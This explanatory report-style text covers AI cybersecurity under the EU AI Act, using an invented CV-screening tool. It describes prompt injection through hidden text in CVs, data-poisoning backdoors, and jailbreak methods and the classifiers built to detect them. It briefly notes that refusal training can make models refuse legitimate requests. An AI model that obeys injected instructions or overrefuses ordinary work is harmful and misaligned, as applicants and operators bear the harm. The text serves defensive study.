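The provider begins with the circumstances: what the system is for, how and where it runs, and which assets need protection. The draft defines circumstances as short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk, and uses "environment" for long-term ones. The shared folder is part of the tool's environment, while a January rush of applications, when tired recruiters stop opening the CVs, would be a circumstance.

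The agency's main assets are the applicants' files, the ranking and the email account. Its other assets are the scoring instructions, the archive of past hiring decisions, and the model with its downloaded components. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide that firms link each asset to the people and organisations involved with it. Doing so here shows that 10,000 strangers a month can put text into a model that controls an email account.

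The vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in the system itself, come next. The PDF converter still discards colour, and the model still can't reliably separate instructions from data. The email function accepts any address, and several employees can edit the archive without leaving a trace.

The provider then lists the threats, meaning what somebody might do with those vulnerabilities. The draft requires links between vulnerabilities, threats and measures, which should expose any vulnerability that no measure covers and any measure that addresses no identified threat.

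The draft also fills some gaps in Article 15. Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with documents that a finished system looks up, and it defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. It defines a "control" as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time, which supports reading the Act's "control for" as limiting the damage. AESIA's list of threats is broader in places, since it includes overloading a system with work and side-channel attacks, which extract information from signs such as response times or power consumption.

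The fourth step is to determine the risks. The draft contains two definitions of risk that could lead to different results. The first comes from the AI Act and combines the probability of harm with its severity. The second defines "cybersecurity risk". It comes from the Cyber Resilience Act and covers loss or disruption from an incident, and a note to it refers to harm "to an organization". When a doctored CV pushes a better candidate out of the top 500, the agency loses very little and may never find out. A company that used only the second definition could therefore conclude that the most common attack on its tool hardly matters. The first definition is safer to follow because it is the AI Act's own.

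The provider then chooses measures, tests them and documents the process. For most kinds of attack, the draft groups the measures by the Act's verbs, from "prevent" to "control". It covers threats to generative models in about a page, without that grouping, although they are the main worry for a tool like this one. Some of the measures against other attacks may also apply to them. The documents must cover every earlier step and the instructions for use, so the agency should learn what it has to do itself.

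The draft is for high-risk systems, though others may use it. It covers only weaknesses specific to AI, so a stolen email password falls under ordinary security rules. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists separate drafts on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and the quality of datasets.

The other two principles concern how much a provider can achieve. The first is that nobody can eliminate all the risks, so following the standard doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. The second is that a provider may use alternative measures where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in the technical documentation. For example, the screening company rents its model and can't retrain it, so it could instead strip hidden text from CVs, restrict the email function, and document why it expects these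 measures to work. It's less clear that a company could use alternatives just because a technique is too expensive. The draft explains the principle by saying that techniques are not equally mature or available for every type of system, which is different from a company being unable to afford them.

### Ranking the threats

The table shows one way the company might rank its threats. The judgements are as invented as the agency.

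| Threat | Likely attacker | Harm | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to send out files | Data thief posing as an applicant | Thousands of people lose control of their personal data | Low: 2 attempts a month | Very high |
| Hidden instruction to rank the applicant first | Applicant | A better candidate loses an interview | High: 48 attempts a month | Moderate |
| False entries in the archive of past decisions | Employee with access | Rankings favour the wrong people for months | Low | High |
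| Rigged component | Supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems | Skewed rankings or leaks | Low | High |
| Extraction of the scoring instructions | Applicant or competitor | The company loses a secret, and applicants can write CVs to suit the formula | Moderate | Low |
| Enormous CVs that overload the tool | Anyone with a grudge | Delays | Low | Low |

Attempts to leak files rank above attempts to gain first place, even though the latter are 24 times as common, because a single leak could affect far more people. Suppose the tool obeys 2% of hidden instructions of either kind. About one applicant a month then gains first place (48 × 0.02 = 0.96) and displaces one other person from the top 500. A leak happens on average once in 25 months (2 × 0.02 = 0.04 a month), but it could expose all 10,000 files in the folder, which averages 400 people a month. Even if losing an interview were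 a hundred times worse than having one's CV leaked, the leaks would do about four times as much harm.

The average doesn't show that the harm would come from occasional leaks. Most months would pass without one, and the company might take this as proof that its defences worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year of 24 attempts is about 38% (1 − 0.98²⁴).

A weakness of ranking attacks by likelihood and severity is that the likelihoods may not hold. Unlike the probability of a disk failure, the probability of an attack depends on people's plans, and two attempts a month could become two hundred after one success. Severity estimates are easier to trust because they depend mostly on what the AI tool can reach. A company that is unsure of its likelihood estimates should probably give severity more weight, and it can reduce severity directly by giving the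 tool access to fewer files.

### What makes a level of protection appropriate

The company now knows where to start, but it still has to decide when it has done enough. That depends first on the system's intended purpose. In CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a companion draft, the intended purpose includes what the provider says in its sales material as well as its manual. If the company's brochure promises shortlisting "without a recruiter opening a single CV", the company can't justify weak protection by saying that recruiters were supposed to check the results.

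The minimum level of protection changes with the state of the art. The companion draft refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which suggests established good practice rather than the newest laboratory method. Comparing a CV's extracted text with what a reader sees on the page costs little and needs no research, so a company that didn't do this would struggle to call its protection appropriate. An experimental training method is much harder to demand, particularly from a company that only rents its model.

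How much more a provider must do depends on the possible harm. *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes scaling the Act's requirements, including those on cybersecurity, to how severe and how uncertain a risk is. The risk of applicants' files leaking is both severe and highly uncertain. Under this proposal, the company can't wait for a first theft before defending against data thieves just because it knows little about them.

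Finally, the provider judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider should first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those it can't remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the agency's tool, removing the ability to attach files would therefore come before adding a filter for suspicious attachments, and a warning in the manual would come last.

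The provider has to make this judgement for each risk and again for all of them together, because small risks can add up. The company might accept one queue-jumper a month, an occasional false entry in the archive and a slight chance of a rigged component, but their combined effect on the ranking could be more than it would have accepted from any one of them.

### The developer's marks for its own work

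The Act doesn't specify who must find the residual risk acceptable. The companion draft assigns that decision to the provider and requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't set any acceptable levels itself.

Critics can fairly object that this lets developers grade themselves. The screening company picks the threats, estimates how likely they are, decides what it will tolerate and announces that the tool has passed. For hiring systems, the Act doesn't require an outside body to check any of this before the tool is sold. Each choice also affects the company's costs. Applicants would bear the consequences of a lenient choice, but they have no part in making it and may not know that the company has made one.

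prEN 18282 limits this freedom somewhat. According to CEN and CENELEC, it provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. But a measure can meet its goal perfectly and still leave too much risk if the goal was modest.

The usual reply is that a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. If a law had required tools to resist 95% of the hidden instructions known in 2024, buyers would know little about how well a compliant tool resists those in circulation now, and companies would have spent their money on passing the old test. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, an older report from the EU's cybersecurity body, ENISA, adds that appropriate measures depend on an analysis of the particular system, and that parts of the field are still being researched. For the agency's tool, for example, a 2% success rate might be tolerable for attacks on the ranking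 but would be hard to defend for attacks on the files.

The need for flexibility is a good argument against writing one number into a statute, but a weaker one for letting the company, which pays for the safeguards, choose the number alone. A regulator could set different limits for different harms and revise them every year, or an outside assessor could approve the company's criteria before the tests begin.

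The Act helps by requiring the provider to put its choices in writing and letting authorities ask to see them. A company that wrote "we accept a 38% chance of leaking 10,000 CVs this year" would have trouble justifying that choice after a leak. This only works if someone reads the documents and the company's estimates are honest.

The public also has a limited view of how committees write the standards. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the cybersecurity draft. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took the matter up with the Commission in late November, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). If providers are to set their own limits under these standards, it seems reasonable that the people affected should at least be able to follow the drafting.

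### What the impossibility proofs establish

Theorems on the limits of guardrails do not prove that guardrails are hopeless, though a developer might also argue in its defence that they do.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component. The model continues whatever text it receives, so each sentence that the bad component is more likely to write than the good one raises the bad component's odds, by Bayes' rule. Suppose training has cut the bad component's share to one in a million, and each such sentence doubles its odds. Twenty sentences multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes the model about as likely to behave badly as to behave well. If further training cuts the share to one in a billion, the attacker needs about thirty sentences. Training that makes bad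 behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore still leaves some prompt that produces it.

The proof assumes that the model resembles such a mixture, with components an attacker can tell apart, and real models may do so only roughly. It also shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not that anyone can find it with reasonable effort. This matters to the agency because most job applicants will give up long before a determined intelligence service would.

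Glukhov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can correctly sort every possible output into permitted and forbidden by its meaning. A user can also ask a capable model to write in code, or collect a forbidden answer in pieces that each look harmless. This rules out a filter that never makes a mistake in either direction, but not one that errs on the safe side. The agency could hold back every CV whose extracted text differs from the visible page, though this would annoy a few applicants whose templates converted badly.

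Both arguments also concern what a model can produce, but the harm depends on what the rest of the system does with that output. If the email program cannot attach files and sends only fixed messages to the address on each application, an attacker who gains full control of the model through a hidden instruction still cannot use it to send the files.

The theorems are therefore decent support for the principle that some risk will remain, and for not treating every successful attack as proof of negligence. But a regulator can't use them to judge whether 2% was a good result or a poor one, and they don't justify a company's decision to connect the model to 10,000 people's files when it only needed to send those people invitations.

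## Training models to withstand attacks

Once the screening company has ranked its threats, it can try to make its models harder to fool. The main method is adversarial training, or training a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. The company rents its language model, so the laboratory would have to do most of this work, but the company could itself train any smaller models it builds into the tool.

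### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the error that remains after an attacker has done their worst:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* for an input and *y* for the correct answer. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as altering each pixel of a picture by up to 3%, and *δ* is one such change. The attacker picks the change that makes the loss largest. E averages this largest loss over all the examples, and the developer picks the parameters that make the average smallest.

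Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the solution by repeating three steps. They take a batch of examples, search for the worst change to each one, and adjust the parameters so that the model does better on the changed examples. The search itself usually takes several small steps. At each one, the program works out which direction to move each feature of the input to increase the loss, moves it slightly, and pulls back any feature that has passed the limit. The program has to search again for every batch because the model's weak points change as it learns.

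With a linear model, the worst change is easy to find by hand. Suppose one part of the screening tool scores a CV by multiplying three features by the weights 1, −2 and 3 and adding the results, and flags the CV as doctored if the score is above zero. A CV with the features (1, 1, 0.5) scores 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the tool flags it. If the applicant can change each feature by at most 0.1, they lower the score most by lowering the first and third features and raising the second. The features become (0.9, 1.1, 0.4) and the score becomes 0.9 − 2.2 + 1.2 = −0.1, so the tool no longer flags the CV. The score has fallen by 0.6, which is 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3).

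Halving all the weights wouldn't help, because the score would fall to 0.25 and the applicant could still move it by 0.3. Training has to change which features the model relies on. With the weights (1, 0, 0), the same CV scores 1 and the applicant can move the score by only 0.1. But this model ignores two features that presumably helped to recognise other doctored CVs, so it will probably make more mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

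The method protects only against changes in *S*, and only if the search comes close to finding the worst of them. Training a model to cope with slightly altered pixels, for example, does not teach it to cope with hidden sentences.

### What it costs

Searching for the worst change requires running the model several times on each example. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimate that the common ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. In *Ignition Phase* (2025), one pass through the data took 19.25 seconds with ordinary training and 123.85 seconds with a 20-step search, about six times as long. Using ordinary training for the first 10 to 30 of 100 passes would save 8% to 25% of the total training time.

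These multiples matter less for a small model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that score text, so it is the closest match to a CV scorer. Its most demanding training runs combined four methods, including swapping words and injecting text. A model with 3 billion parameters needed about nine hours on four H100 chips, which a software company could easily afford.

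The loss of accuracy on ordinary images is harder to avoid. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The table shows the results for the most robust model on each of two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger pictures in a thousand categories).

| Benchmark | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, under attack |
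|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Part of the gap exists because the best ordinary models differ in design from the robust ones. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the robust models scored 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on average, depending on the benchmark. The newest robust model in the comparison dates from 2024, so better ones may exist now. Robustness has improved, but slowly, given that Mądry and colleagues had already reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2017.

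More computing power alone probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90%, and that matching human performance with existing methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. In a small test, people also labelled only about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, because the attack had changed some so much that the original label no longer fitted. To meet a 100% requirement, a model would have to label a picture as a horse even when people no longer think it shows one.

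Training against stronger attacks can also lower a model's ordinary accuracy while barely improving its accuracy under attack. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), allowing attacks to make larger changes during training cut ordinary accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised accuracy under attack only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

The recruitment agency receives 10,000 applications a month and 50 doctored CVs. If training lowered accuracy on honest CVs by one percentage point, the model would make about 100 more mistakes a month, twice the number of doctored CVs. Unless those extra mistakes were trivial, the training would do more harm than good, even if it stopped every attempt to gain first place. The result could be different for attempts to steal files, which do far more harm when they succeed. The losses on image benchmarks may not carry over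 to CVs, so the company would have to measure its own.

Average accuracy can also hide who is most affected by a model's errors. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviews evidence that adversarial training widens the differences in accuracy between classes, which are categories such as "cat" and "lorry" rather than groups of people. A hiring company should still check whether its model's mistakes now fall more heavily on some groups, such as older applicants.

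The training can also make a model leak more about its training data. Cresswell cites an experiment in which all six defences against adversarial examples made it easier to work out whether a particular record was in that data. Article 15 of the AI Act covers both kinds of attack, so a provider could weaken its protection against confidentiality attacks while improving its protection against adversarial examples.

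### Certified defences

Adversarial training always carries the risk that its search missed the worst change to an input and that a better attacker will find it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out how strong a guarantee one such method can give. The method works with almost any classifier.

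The developer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original input can't overturn the vote, because the noise drowns it out. More exactly, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than the radius *R*:

*R* = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the vote for the most common answer and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose *σ* is 0.25, the winner gets 97.7% of the votes and the runner-up the other 2.3%. The values of Φ⁻¹ are then about 2 and −2, so *R* is 0.125 × 4 = 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to this radius could change one pixel by half its range, or a thousand pixels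 by about 1.6% of their range each.

At that radius, Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct answer for 49% of ImageNet pictures, using a model that classified 67% of unaltered pictures correctly. Later methods do better. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) remove the noise from each copy before classifying it, and train the classifier to handle the errors this introduces. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* reports the best certified results so far on three benchmarks.

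The votes take a lot of computing. The 2019 method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per picture. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RRISE* that this would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for 50,000 pictures. They trained a second model to predict the vote in one step. Its certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of the slower method's, and after about 100,000 inputs it had saved as much computing as its training used.

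However, a certificate is easy to misunderstand. It establishes only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can still be wrong, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. A screening tool that gave every applicant 50 points would receive a perfect certificate. If an attacker has already altered the input, the certificate may apply to the wrong answer that the attacker wanted. The usual certificates also don't cover rotated pictures or backdoors. Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers who can see the certificates may use them to guide their search.

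A certificate also depends on how it measures the size of a change. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a model that was correct and certified on 76.2% of samples at the radius researchers usually report, but on only 69.4% at the radius needed to cover the attacks it was meant to stop. A buyer who saw only the higher figure would overestimate the protection.

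For CVs, it isn't clear what the radius should measure. A hidden sentence may add only ten words to a thousand-word CV, but they can tell the system to rank the applicant first. Developers can instead seek a statistical guarantee that a system misses no more than a certain share of attacks. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) offers one for language models that screen for attacks. The guarantee holds only while new attacks come from the same mix as the test sample, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

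### Training language models

Attackers can send a language model any text and aren't limited to small changes, so developers can't easily specify the set *S*. They mostly train the model on collected examples of what attackers write, paired with how it should respond.

One method is to train the model to refuse. The developer collects requests that the model should turn down, then trains it on examples of suitable refusals or rewards it for refusing. This makes forbidden content harder to get, because a jailbreak has to overcome the refusal. It does little to protect the screening tool, because ranking an applicant first is an ordinary task, and the problem is that the applicant ordered it. Refusal training can also make the model refuse legitimate requests, a drawback similar to the loss of accuracy. For example, a model that has learned to avoid anything about hacking might refuse to assess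 a security tester's CV.

Developers can also train on transcripts of attacks that worked. They replace the model's bad response with a good one, train on the corrected transcript, and then look for new attacks on the improved model. This is the same loop as before, except that a person or another model does the searching. The results depend on how inventive the attackers are. If they are all English-speaking engineers, for example, the model may remain easy to fool in Portuguese.

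Training can also teach a model to treat instructions and data differently, and OpenAI built a dataset for this that teaches models to rank instructions by source. For the screening tool, the laboratory could take thousands of CVs, make a copy of each with a hidden instruction, and train the model to give both versions the same score. The examples would also need harmless sentences that resemble orders, such as "I approved candidates for interview", or the model might learn to ignore relevant experience. Even then, the model would still read instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, so it would have only a strong tendency to treat them differently.

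### How far the gains carry over

Training a model to withstand attacks helps most against attacks like those in its training data. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance research (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), concludes that defences built around fixed attacks often do worse against unfamiliar ones.

A test in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) shows how this can happen. Searching for harmful text is slow, so some developers disturb the numbers inside the model during training instead. In the test, a search program attacked models trained this way by adding ten tokens to the end of the prompt. These attacks succeeded 88% of the time against the standard version of the method and 52% against the paper's new version. A model trained directly on harmful text resisted best. The test was unusually hard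 because the prompts had only 12 to 20 tokens and the attack was nearly as long as some of them. A CV is much longer, so the gap between the methods might be smaller there.

Image classifiers have a similar problem. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested leading robust models against several kinds of change and found that average accuracy under attack was 23.5 percentage points higher than worst-case accuracy. An attacker will choose the worst case, so a developer that publishes only the average makes its model look safer than it is. Talluri also cites a new way of writing jailbreaks that raised the success rate against one defended language model from 2% to 50%, though such adaptive attacks are mainly a problem for testing.

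The training is still useful because most applicants copy a trick they have read about, and a model that resists the common tricks will stop most of these attempts. But a model trained to resist orders to rank an applicant first may not resist orders to email files, so the agency needs figures on how well the model resists each.

### Keeping poisoned data out

Data poisoning lets attackers exploit the training process itself. Developers used to take some comfort in the size of their datasets because they assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

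Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this theory was wrong, at least for the attacks they tried. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The team wanted the finished model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

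With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack did not work with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how much poison the attacker needed.

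Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that laboratories normally do afterwards. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The largest models now in use also have far more than 13 billion parameters. Still, one person could write 250 documents, and a developer can no longer dismiss the threat just because its dataset is huge.

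The finding also means that a developer should judge a filter by how many poisoned documents get through rather than by the percentage it removes. If an attacker plants 250 documents, a filter that removes 60% of them leaves 100, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments. But if the attacker plants 25,000, a filter that removes 99% still leaves 250. A developer should therefore also limit how many documents any one source can contribute.

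A developer can keep provenance records of where each item in the training data came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. It can also store a hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. If the company trains on the agency's archive of past hiring decisions, it should first get the agency to log changes to the archive and limit who can make them. The records won't prevent an insider from adding false entries, but they let the company find and remove everything that person touched. The same precautions apply to documents that a finished system looks up.

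Filtering means looking for items that seem wrong. The company could compare the archive's "successful" applicants with the payroll, which should expose people who were never hired. It could also look for features that predict success suspiciously well, such as an interest in falconry. Filters are weaker against poison that looks ordinary. Souly and colleagues mention research in which attackers taught a model a particular response without including that response in the training data. A filter that searched for the response would find nothing.

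For third-party components, the company can download the file from its maker, check the maker's digital signature, and keep using that exact version until it has tested a new one. It should also prefer file formats that can't run code when the tool opens them. A valid signature can still come from a dishonest maker, so the company also has to test the component, for example by changing only the school on a CV and checking whether the job title changes. This test would expose the rigged classifier that favours one cookery school only if the company tried that school.

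Souly and colleagues note that defenders have one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. The developer can only do this if it has kept the data.

### Technique or evidence

A regulator could require developers to use adversarial training, or it could require them to show that their systems resist attacks, however they achieve it. If the rule names a technique, an inspector can easily check whether a company has used it, and a small company knows what it has to do.

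But a company could comply by training against a weak attack that searches for only one step, which would do little to help its model resist stronger ones. The screening company couldn't comply at all because it rents its model, even if removing hidden text from CVs would protect applicants better. And if the named technique reduced accuracy by a percentage point, the agency's honest applicants could end up worse off.

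For attacks on inputs, it makes more sense to require evidence that a defence works. The company could run the same set of CVs, with and without hidden instructions, through the tool before and after adding the defence. It would report the attack success rate for each kind of harm, including for attacks it had not used in training. It would also report any change in accuracy on CVs without hidden instructions, both overall and for different groups of applicants. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such evidence could also support procurement rules and certification by outside bodies. A certificate could count as evidence if the company stated what size and kind of change to the input it covered.

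Under such a rule, the company may choose easy attacks for its own test. A regulator or an outside tester could reduce this problem by supplying some of the attacks and keeping them secret until the test.

Poisoning is different because a developer can't show by testing that a model has no backdoor. Someone who doesn't know the trigger could run a million tests and see nothing unusual. For poisoning, a rule could reasonably name specific precautions, such as keeping provenance records, restricting who can change the training data and checking where components come from. These precautions cost little compared with training a model, and an inspector can verify them. A developer that skipped them would also have trouble finding the poisoned documents after an attack, or working out which of its other models had been trained on them.

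## Detecting attacks while a system runs

Some attacks still work on a well-trained model, so developers also use attack detection, which means monitoring a running system's inputs, outputs or internal signals for signs of an attack. Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires this of high-risk systems where appropriate. Detection suits the screening company better than adversarial training does, because the company can put a detector in front of a model it only rents.

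### What to watch and what to do about it

The company can check each CV before the language model receives it, for example by comparing the extracted text with the visible page. It can also check the model's output. An email to an outside address with 300 files attached is suspicious whatever the CV contained. A score of 96 is harder to judge, because it looks the same whether the applicant earned it or put an instruction in the CV telling the model to give it. To catch the second case, the detector has to compare the output with the input and flag, for instance, an applicant with two years' experience who got top marks for a job that needs ten.

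Whoever runs the model can also monitor its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. The laboratory can do this, but the screening company can't, because it sees only the model's input and output text.

Patterns across an account can reveal an attacker whose individual messages look harmless. Someone refining a jailbreak, for example, usually gets many refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used this to identify the real attackers in a paid test of Anthropic's models, counting only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. The signal is less useful against job applicants who attack a screening company's system, because they have no account with the laboratory. The laboratory sees only the screening company sending it 50 attacks a month, and could end up suspending that company even though it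 is the victim.

After an alert, a system can block the input or output, escalate the case to a better detector or a person, log it for later, or suspend the account. The right choice depends on which actions the company can undo. It can correct a score at any time before the interviews, so it could run a slow, careful detector overnight and hold back the doubtful scores. But it can't recall an email, so a detector has to check each email before it is sent.

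### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its jailbreak detectors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers trained on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers of each kind, and the team added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. One classifier checks the user's prompt. The other estimates, after every token of the reply, how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

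Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifier-guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier was triggered, which shows that a good detector is of little use unless the surrounding software acts on its output.

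An early version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers refused too many harmless requests. A later version stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone, while increasing refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty eventually found one universal jailbreak.

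Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could get a forbidden request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking text. They could also have the model reply in code words, which looked innocent to an output classifier that checked only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then keeps checking the prompt and reply together as the model writes. Code words help an attacker less when the classifier also checks the message that introduced them.

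The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair, so the team used two stages. A classifier that needed less compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate one. The first classifier could tolerate more false alarms because the traffic it flagged got a second check instead of an immediate refusal.

In the newest version, an activation probe does the first check. The probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results:

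*p* = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

Here *ψ* is the list of activations, *W* the weights and *b* a constant. The function σ turns the total, *z*, into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. In training, they averaged the probe's totals over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't cause a whole reply to be flagged.

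The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the two totals:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the probe's total is 2, or an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier's is −3, or about 5%. The combined total is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or 44%, and the system refuses if that is above its threshold. Combining the two helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

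### One vulnerability in 198,000 queries

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design by paying people to attack it, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted a serious vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The first row of the table shows their own rebuild of the 2025 system.

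| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

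The newest system's rate is almost four times lower than the oldest one's, but it is based on a single vulnerability. If the newest system were no better, red-teamers would expect to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time (e^−3.7 × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12). The standard 95% confidence interval for one observed vulnerability runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Over 198,000 queries, that is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the oldest system's 0.019. To exclude the oldest system's rate by this standard, the red-teamers would have needed to run about 300,000 queries and find only one vulnerability.

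This calculation also treats queries as independent, but red-teamers mostly revise what they tried before. They made the 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour, so many were presumably small variations. Later red-teamers also got sample questions with marking schemes, and larger rewards for universal attacks, which probably made the test harder for the newer systems. The evidence favours the newest system, but it doesn't support a claim that it is four times as safe.

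Nobody in the paid test found an attack that got the newest system to answer all eight questions. But experts outside the test did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) then reported a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

Refusals of real traffic fell by about a third, from 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuild of the older system to 0.05% in their new one. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which makes the fall look larger. The saving in computing is much clearer and may matter more to a regulator, because a developer can hardly call a safeguard unaffordable when it costs so little to run.

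### False alarms and missed attacks

The screening company needs a detector for prompt injection, which has to recognise an inserted instruction even when it contains no forbidden content. A jailbreak detector may miss such an instruction because it looks for forbidden content.

Suppose the company buys a detector that catches 90% of CVs with hidden instructions and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Of the recruitment agency's 50 doctored CVs a month, the detector catches 45 and misses five. It also flags about 100 of the 9,950 clean CVs, so fewer than a third of its alerts are real attacks. This is mostly because attacks are rare, and at the rate found in the real CVs from hireEZ, fewer than one alert in ten would be a real attack.

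If a recruiter needs five minutes per alert, 145 alerts take about 12 hours a month, which the agency can probably manage. But real detectors often raise more false alarms. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 web pages with injections, most of them from real websites, and made a clean copy of each. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to pick out the attacks, it caught about 97% but also flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. On the agency's CVs, that would mean at least 1,400 alerts a month, which would take about three weeks of full-time work to review.

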